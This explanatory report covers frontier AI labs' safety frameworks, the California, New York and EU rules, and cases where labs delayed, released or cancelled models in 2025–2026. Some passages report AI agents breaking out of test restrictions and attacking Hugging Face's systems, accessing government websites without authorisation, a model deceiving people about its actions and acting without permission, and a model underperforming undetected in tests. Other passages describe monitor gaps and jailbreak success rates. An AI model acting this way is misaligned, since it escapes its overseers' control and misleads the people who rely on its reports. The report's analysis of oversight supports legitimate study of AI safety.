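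The European Union's rules are stronger. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and must show compliance in other ways. Signatories must consider at least CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market.

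The Code normally requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model as well. A company is excused if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and can't find qualified evaluators. A company may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, but it writes the criteria itself, so Larch's developer would still choose how much risk to accept.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larch's developer had a turnover of $20 billion, it could be fined up to $600 million, more than the $500 million that delaying Larch would have cost it. California's maximum fine for a single violation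 would be one five-hundredth of the cost of the delay.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger threshold? | The developer | The developer | The developer, covering at least the risks the Code names |
| Must outsiders test the model? | No, but the developer must explain how it uses them | No | Usually, under the Code |
| Who enforces the rules? | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
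| Can an outsider stop a release? | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but doesn't approve releases in advance |

None of these laws requires a developer to wait for a regulator's approval, as the maker of an airliner must. The Commission comes closest, but it would probably act after a model was on sale. Its powers also concern models on the European market, so a model a company keeps for its own research may fall outside them. SB 53 covers internal use, but mainly through the summaries the developer writes.

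### What stays with the lab

Outside evaluators can show that a model is able to break into a network, that a monitor has gaps, or that the evidence for a conclusion is too weak. Prosecutors can establish that a company failed to follow its own framework. Outsiders find it much harder to show that a danger is absent, for the same reasons the labs do. A model that hides an ability from OpenAI could hide it from METR too, and an evaluator who relies on the lab's benchmark scores repeats any errors in them.

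An outside test adds the most when it doesn't share the weaknesses of the lab's own tests, so evaluators need to design their own tasks and use their own methods to elicit the model's abilities. Three days of access before a launch is rarely enough for that, which is a good argument for longer pilots.

Even if outside assessors had complete access, the lab would still choose how much risk to accept. If they confirmed every figure in Larch's safety case, and lawyers confirmed that the company had followed its framework, the company could release Larch in California or New York on its own judgement. It could do the same in Europe unless the Commission intervened.

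An outside evaluator's findings can still reach someone with the power to delay a release, such as the OpenAI board committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted report. The report will affect a decision only if it arrives in time and the directors act on it.

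## Have labs held models back because of their own findings?

Labs have held models back several times because of their own staff's findings. Since they adopted safety frameworks, the delays of known length have lasted about three months at most, and OpenAI has cancelled one release. In other cases, labs found a possible danger, switched on stronger safeguards and released the model with no visible delay.

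### OpenAI's finding about Astra

The best publicly documented case is OpenAI's Astra. In early August 2026, OpenAI's staff ran new tests of the model's coding and hacking skills. On the evening of 6 August they concluded they could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and OpenAI announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights. Work that already met them continued.

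A White House official confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had also told the US government it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of cyber risk.

The staff then gathered more evidence, and on 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The company had tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra's best success rate at making V8 run an attacker's code was 31.5 percent. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

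Another result bore directly on OpenAI's ability to contain its own models. OpenAI built 22 challenges around software similar to what it uses internally, including tools that control what a model can send to the internet. Astra broke 10 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Within 12 hours, Astra had found a previously unknown flaw and used it to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Astra also successfully attacked a widely used browser, though that took longer.

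This evidence left some room to rate Astra High instead of Critical. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to many hardened systems, but the company described successful attacks on only one browser and one operating system. Irregular, the outside security firm, had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose Critical, which brought stricter duties, and the UK government's testers later supported that rating.

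OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the danger. OpenAI hadn't given its original launch date, so the delay may have been shorter than 27 days.

### What the framework caused and what the incident caused

OpenAI was already slowing down when its staff reached the finding about Astra. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

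OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. On 1 September, the company linked this pause to the Hugging Face incident but gave no exact dates. It had traced the attack to its own models by about 19 July, and a two-week pause that began then would have ended before the Astra finding. In the days before the announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

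Because of the finding of 7 August, OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and delayed the release. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to more secure systems first, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move.

It is harder to say why OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August after setting higher standards for the training environment. If the hold began with the two-week pause in late July, it lasted roughly five weeks. OpenAI attributed its slower pace to the incident, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its research, but did not say how much each contributed.

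OpenAI's briefing to journalists made the causes even less clear. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had shown how urgent they were. Forlini also described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety.

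Judging by the dates alone, the incident explains the halt in training, and the framework explains most of what happened to Astra after 7 August. OpenAI had begun rebuilding its research systems in July, and Astra needed the same isolation and monitoring, so the company could meet its new requirements sooner than if it had started in August. Without the incident, the Astra finding might therefore have caused a longer delay. OpenAI might also have interpreted its duty more narrowly, since its framework requires a halt at Critical only until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

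The slowdown was expensive. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. It uses detectors to examine a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to larger AI systems. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing alone.

### The safeguards that OpenAI relied on

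OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. OpenAI's tests showed large improvements over Sol on both.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Refused jailbreaks seeking high-risk biological help | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Tried to break into a decoy system when given very hard hacking tasks | 56% | Never |
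| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 7.3% | Never |
| Took a specified unauthorised action after finding a message board for agents | 52% | Never |

The jailbreak figures exaggerate the contrast, because OpenAI's attacking models had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models such as Sol. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which is some evidence that Astra had learned to resist attacks beyond those it was trained on.

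Refusals alone would still be weak protection. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore added classifiers that block dangerous answers, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts, and bans. Four outside firms attacked the whole system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ways to get help with developing attacks, and the company then blocked those methods. One part of that search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or more than eight days on 1,000 older chips.

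Limits on access had a large effect too. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92 percent for vetted users in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The ability remains in the model, so OpenAI's protection depends heavily on vetting those users well and keeping their accounts secure.

The results on Astra's own behaviour are encouraging but harder to interpret. Astra recognised tests more often than Sol did, and the decoy test came from the same set of hacking problems as the Hugging Face incident. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that the lack of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in other settings.

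For public use, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause or end a conversation when Astra seems to be acting without permission. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. For some requests from outside software, it can send an alert but can't stop the conversation.

The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal report about these safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI went ahead even though it had found that Astra could underperform in tests without being detected. It reasoned that the worrying results came mostly from experiments in which staff had told the model to evade its monitors.

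Opinions differed on how reassuring the pause was. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered it a good sign. Toner argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whatever that turns out to be, not a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but warned that how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify a model's alignment.

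OpenAI paused training again in the week before 28 September, less than a month after restarting its largest run. It stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, accessed government websites without authorisation. The company apparently no longer considered its August standards sufficient. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes it as promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

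### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was also more deceptive about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

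Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would focus on making later models safer. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said only that the company had chosen not to release it. Zeff's description fits later events best, because OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November and doesn't appear to have released GPT-6.1.

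This is the strongest known case of a lab acting on an unwelcome result. The model was close to launch and more useful than the one OpenAI was selling, and OpenAI's own researchers had raised the problem. OpenAI attributed the decision to the model's results in alignment tests, not to a new capability threshold.

The company gave up fairly little, though. GPT-6.2 came out about seven weeks later, and its name suggests that it continued the same line of models. A company that can replace a model that quickly loses only a few weeks of sales by discarding one. Discarding a model would be much harder if the company expected every successor to have the same fault.

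### Findings that led to safeguards without a visible delay

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, although it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's biology threshold. It activated its ASL-3 protections the same day. These included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. That would make it harder for a thief to copy the model's weights unnoticed.

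Because the protections were ready, Anthropic's promise to pause, which was still in force, didn't require a delay.

OpenAI followed a similar course two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. When it launched the agent on 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated a model as High in biology for the first time. It said that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. It had already announced plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security in June, as its models approached the threshold.

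The closest Google case is Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems, which the company released on 1 August 2025. Google reported that the model had reached the company's early warning level for help with CBRN weapons and that Google had added protections as a precaution. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have announced a delay or cancellation because of such a finding.

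A launch without delay can be a sign of good planning, since a lab that always built its safeguards early enough would never have to postpone a launch. But a lab also controls when it completes an assessment, so it could wait until its safeguards were ready before concluding that a model might be dangerous, and outsiders would still see a launch without delay. That suspicion doesn't apply to Astra, because OpenAI announced its finding weeks before it was ready to release the model.

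### Anthropic and the Mythos models

In February 2019, before the safety frameworks existed, OpenAI judged its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full and released it in stages over the rest of the year, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jack Clark, who publicly argued for that decision, later co-founded Anthropic.

In April 2026, Anthropic similarly held back Claude Mythos Preview. AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws in internal tests, 99 percent of which remained unpatched. When asked to build a working attack on the Firefox browser, the model succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the previous model.

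Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model, some of them through Project Glasswing, a joint effort with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple. It also offered $100 million in usage credits. In this case, delaying general release could directly reduce the danger, because each flaw that software makers fixed beforehand left one fewer for attackers to use.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't seem to have required any of this. None of its thresholds concerns cyberattacks, and two months earlier the company had dropped its general promise to pause, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy set no conditions that a model had to meet before release.

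Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its policy required. That is to its credit, but because the restriction was voluntary, Anthropic could have lifted it at any time without breaking a rule. The policy also gave outsiders no standard for judging when the danger had fallen enough to end the restriction.

In June, Anthropic released a version of Mythos with stronger protections. Dianne Penn, a head of product there, told Axios that the launch was "deliberately more conservative". Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepted that the slow roll-out was justified, but wrote that someone had apparently jailbroken the guardrails shortly after the release. According to The Next Web, the White House then shut the release down. If so, Anthropic had concluded from its own assessment that it was ready to proceed, and the government disagreed.

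### Anthropic's pauses later in 2026

On 14 August 2026, a week after OpenAI announced the Astra finding, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its new Risk Report. But *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 2 September the company had revealed that it too had temporarily paused some advanced training amid concern about rogue agents.

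Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models needed. It had also restricted employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

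The restriction on staff makes this pause broader than most. A lab that only postpones a public release can keep using the model to speed up its own research, so the risks from internal use remain. Anthropic also plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train later ones.

Amodei also had a political purpose. He favours laws that would stop companies from training or deploying new models without suitable safeguards, and he presented Anthropic's restraint as an example that could push rivals to do the same. The policy doesn't appear to have required this pause either. Anthropic chose the standard its classifiers failed, so it can also decide in January that they have met it.

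### What the cases have in common

| Model | Finding | Action | Length of delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic couldn't rule out its biology threshold | Activated ASL-3 protections | None visible | Released |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology | Added biological safeguards | None visible | Released |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Reached Google's early warning level for CBRN | Added protections | None visible | Released |
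| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Found thousands of serious flaws and could exploit them | Limited access to about 50 organisations | Two to three months | Safer version released in June |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability, then confirmed it | Paused non-compliant work and delayed release | At most 27 days after the finding | Released with limits on cyber use |
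| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception and more unauthorised action | Cancelled the release | No later release known | GPT-6.2 launched about seven weeks later |
| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Misuse classifiers below Anthropic's standard | Paused general release and limited some internal use | Six weeks planned | Undecided in early December |

In four of the seven cases, the lab found or suspected a dangerous ability, added safeguards and released the same model. The Mythos case was similar, except that the public received a safer version. This is how if-then commitments should work, provided the safeguards are good enough. So far, reaching a capability threshold has mainly meant that a lab must add safeguards, and it has delayed a model only until they were built.

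OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the only known case in which a finding led a lab to abandon a release. No lab is known to have abandoned a whole line of models, or stopped making models more capable, because of an internal assessment.

The frameworks also explain less of this record than their prominence suggests. They called for the safeguards on Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Deep Think and Astra, but the longest restriction, on Mythos, and Anthropic's November pause went beyond what Anthropic's policy required. OpenAI's framework requires protection against misalignment for a Critical model, so it may have contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1. OpenAI said publicly, however, that it cancelled the model because it wasn't reliable enough.

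Labs may have had other reasons for caution. Freedman told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause, and several senior safety staff had already left. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the government was working out how to review new models. A pause that helps a company keep its staff or reassure officials can still make people safer, but it is weaker evidence that the company would stop without outside scrutiny or such benefits.

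### Decisions that outsiders can't see

The public cases are few and probably unrepresentative. Suppose ten assessments by Larch's developer each reveal a problem that should delay a model. The company delays four of the models, announces those delays and says nothing about the other six problems. Outsiders would know of only four serious findings and see that the company acted on all of them, although it acted on only four of the ten.

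Outsiders can also underestimate how cautious labs are, because they may not hear about every delay. A lab might test an early version of a model, dislike the results and train it for another month without telling anyone. Anthropic mentioned its own training pause only after OpenAI had announced one, so other pauses could easily have gone unreported.

Outsiders may know that a lab has withheld a model without knowing why. Anthropic said in August that it didn't plan to release its internal Model 2. Axios noted that the company was not slowing development more broadly. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

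Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might plausibly have kept Model 2 private because it was too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. If danger was the reason, Model 2 belongs in the table as a second abandoned release. If Anthropic built it purely for its own research, keeping it private is not evidence of restraint and may have given the company an advantage.

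Labs could make this record much easier to interpret with little effort. For each assessment of a frontier model, including models they never release, they could publish the launch date planned before the assessment, what the safety reviewers recommended, and what management decided. If OpenAI had disclosed Astra's original launch date, readers could have seen how long the finding delayed the model.

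## Have labs broken or rewritten their own rules?

Critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking safety promises, and Anthropic has admitted lapses. Labs have also rewritten their rules, and one did so eight days before it had to comply with the rule it changed. Either way, a lab can proceed with a model without a protection it once promised, but rewrites are usually public and may have good reasons.

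### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the case could become the first test of SB 53, the California law that makes large developers follow their published frameworks.

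The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One column lists the safeguards that a High cyber rating requires, including protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. The next column describes the risk that a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy might get past the systems that confine and monitor it. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

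The Midas Project reads the list of safeguards literally, so a High cyber rating alone requires them. OpenAI says the safeguards are required only if the model also has long-range autonomy. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promises to make the intended meaning explicit in a later version.

The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one. On OpenAI's reading, the cyber rule would add little to another table in the framework, which already proposes a misalignment report for any model with both long-range autonomy and a High rating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that predates the dispute, also took a High cyber rating to trigger the safeguards, though it qualified this with "probably". OpenAI's reading still makes some sense, because a model that can't work alone for long is unlikely to escape anyone's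 control.

#### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even under OpenAI's interpretation of its rules, it had to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it.

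Some evidence in the system card suggests otherwise. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and found it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That falls short of carrying out a whole attack unaided, but it is a reason to doubt that the ability could be safely ruled out. The Midas Project also pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

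OpenAI used opposite burdens of proof for cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule this out, though it had no definitive evidence. Its tests couldn't rule out long-range autonomy either, yet it treated that ability as absent. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the rule.

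OpenAI did have some protection. For five months it had been monitoring its staff's use of internal models in Codex, and it thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring checked the model's actions only after they had happened, and OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. So if the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI probably didn't have them.

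OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no ruling on the allegation by early December. Nolan also reported the Midas Project's argument that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. That criticism holds whichever reading is right, because OpenAI wrote the rule itself and published the interpretation it needed on the day of the release.

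Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, the kind of behaviour the disputed safeguards are meant to prevent. The attack doesn't prove a breach in February, since it involved other models in a test without the usual protections. But Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the agents' behaviour met the framework's definition of Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI later described Astra as its first Critical model, so it evidently hadn't given the July models that rating.

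### Missing risk tiers and California's lawsuit

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September 2026. OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations, to assess new models for four kinds of risk and sort them into tiers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

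This is easier to check than the February allegation, because anyone can look for the tiers in the system cards. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the governance framework explained how its practices met the regulations. OpenAI had already written in the governance framework that the two documents together describe its practices.

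That reply works better for cyberattacks, which both documents cover, than for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess as a category. OpenAI published plenty of evidence about whether Astra ignored instructions or evaded its monitors, but it didn't publish a verdict on how serious the risk was or which of the promised protections were therefore required. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, but if so, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the matching safeguards.

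California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 15 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it assured the public its tests were strictly controlled while omitting or removing safeguards.

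According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and heavily edited messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

California brought the case under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. If it wins, a lab could face penalties for misdescribing its safety practices even if its framework is too vague to enforce. The case could also show whether OpenAI broke internal rules that outsiders have never seen.

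### Late reports and admitted lapses

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. Critics said the card had too little detail, and in August about 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google argued that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model. But the public was already using the model, and calling it experimental did not make it harder to misuse.

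The delays at xAI were longer. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 and planned to finish it by 10 May, but didn't publish the final version until 20 August. On 9 July, while the framework was still a draft, it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a model card. The card appeared six weeks later.

Outsiders who learn a lab's reasons weeks after a release can't challenge the decision while it still matters. A late report doesn't mean the lab skipped its tests, and nobody has shown that either delay caused harm. California's law now requires a report with each new frontier model, so a similar delay there could bring a penalty.

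Anthropic has reported several of its own failures. In October 2024 it said that during its policy's first year it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic elicitation techniques out of certain tests. The omission was more serious than the delay, because testers who don't draw out a model's full abilities can mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

Anthropic's most serious admission came in August 2026, when it disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for about eleven months. Its policy requires it to report such departures, and it also promises a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures.

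Self-reporting makes it hard to compare labs. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search, even if the second has broken more rules. Anthropic's longer list of admitted lapses is therefore poor evidence that it complies less than its rivals.

### Anthropic's narrower security rule

Anthropic changed its security rules on 14 May 2025. Its policy required ASL-3 security, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, for any model that could help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. ASL-3 security already didn't have to stop the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version extended this exemption to all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders.

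Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard no longer covered these people, who are best placed to take the weights, but it still covered other employees, who would first have to break in.

Anthropic gave two reasons in its record of changes. It said the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It also said few employees could steal the weights anyway. For the danger of AI doing research by itself, Anthropic was more worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require a theft.

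The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unprotected model. Anthropic couldn't undo that the way it can fix a jailbreak. It may still be right that such a theft is unlikely. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days after changing the ASL-3 standard and declared that it had met the standard, and readers can't tell whether it would have met the earlier version.

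Earlier revisions had loosened other requirements. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. It also removed a fixed safety margin between the models it tested and the level it considered dangerous, because there wasn't enough scientific basis for a precise figure. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

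Most of these changes have a sensible explanation, and the same revisions added new thresholds and internal reports. But Anthropic wrote both the rules and the explanations for changing them. A company learns most about how burdensome a safeguard is just before it needs that safeguard, which is also when it has the strongest motive to conclude that the safeguard is unnecessary.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

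Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has included a clause that allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If OpenAI uses the clause, it must still avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

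Whether the risk would rise depends on how many weaknesses the two companies' safeguards share. Suppose the safeguards on Larch, the invented model, stop 95 percent of attackers, and a rival's stop 50 percent. If the two fail independently, an attacker who tries both models has about a 53 percent chance of getting help from at least one (1 − 0.95 × 0.5). If Larch's developer then relaxes its safeguards to stop 60 percent, still more than the rival's, that chance rises to 70 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.5). But if every trick that works on Larch also works on the rival's model, the chance is 50 percent both before and after the change.

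So if OpenAI applies its condition on overall risk honestly, it should seldom be able to use the clause. The promise to stay safer than the rival is a much weaker protection, because several labs with the same clause could all drop to just above the standard of the least careful company and still truthfully say they were safer. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause so far, and it would have to disclose this publicly if it did.

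### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made the largest rule change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0. In version 2.2, it had promised not to develop or release a potentially catastrophic model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

It also said that if those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same level of assurance. If Anthropic couldn't find any, it would withdraw a released model and replace it with a less capable one, or delete the weights of a model it couldn't secure. If a model still in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented" that security. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harshest steps.

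| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic commitment | Not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To carry out Anthropic's own planned protections and recommend stronger ones for the whole industry |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Equivalent interim measures; otherwise withdraw the model or delete its weights | No general duty to stop |
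| Training more capable models | Pause until the required security is in place | Delay only in certain situations involving rivals |
| AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | At minimum, security against theft by states | Ambitious security research; strong protection against states is an industry recommendation |
| When the board learns of a decision to proceed | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after management approves the Risk Report |
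| Public reporting | Key materials about tests and releases | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic kept a duty to delay only for highly capable models, and only if it clearly leads the field or all its close rivals can show that their risks are contained. If a single rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

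Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Under the old policy, uncertainty required more caution, because Anthropic had to add safeguards if it couldn't show that a model was below a threshold. The new policy gives it no duty to delay if it can't establish what its rivals are doing.

#### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic said the old policy had partly worked. It said the need to meet ASL-3 had pushed the company to build better filters against biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

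Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its tests left it unsure whether its models had crossed one, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Meanwhile, the US government had moved away from regulation and towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Anthropic expected the next levels of protection to be much harder to reach alone. It cited RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considers that level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have made sure it met its future requirements by defining them loosely, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

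Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The defence is that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful companies, and that withdrawing a promise openly is better than keeping it on paper and breaking it later.

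### Would a lone pause help less careful rivals?

A pause at one company gives its rivals time to catch up, but it makes the world less safe only if it adds more risk through rivals than it removes at the company. Suppose that continuing to develop Larch creates a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and that rival models together create a four-in-1,000 chance. If a pause removes Larch's share and raises the rivals' share to 4.5 in 1,000, the total risk falls from 5 in 1,000 to 4.5. If the rivals' share rises to 6 in 1,000 instead, the total rises to 6.

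That is more likely if the pause is long, if the company that pauses is much more careful than the others, and if its lead gives it real influence over them. Anthropic estimates none of these. It writes only that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe", which is true but would justify almost any decision to continue.

Every leading lab can also make the same argument about the others. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each believe they are more responsible than their competitors, none of them will stop, even if all three would prefer that everyone pause. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and wants governments to solve it, but in the meantime its new policy gives the other labs another reason not to wait.

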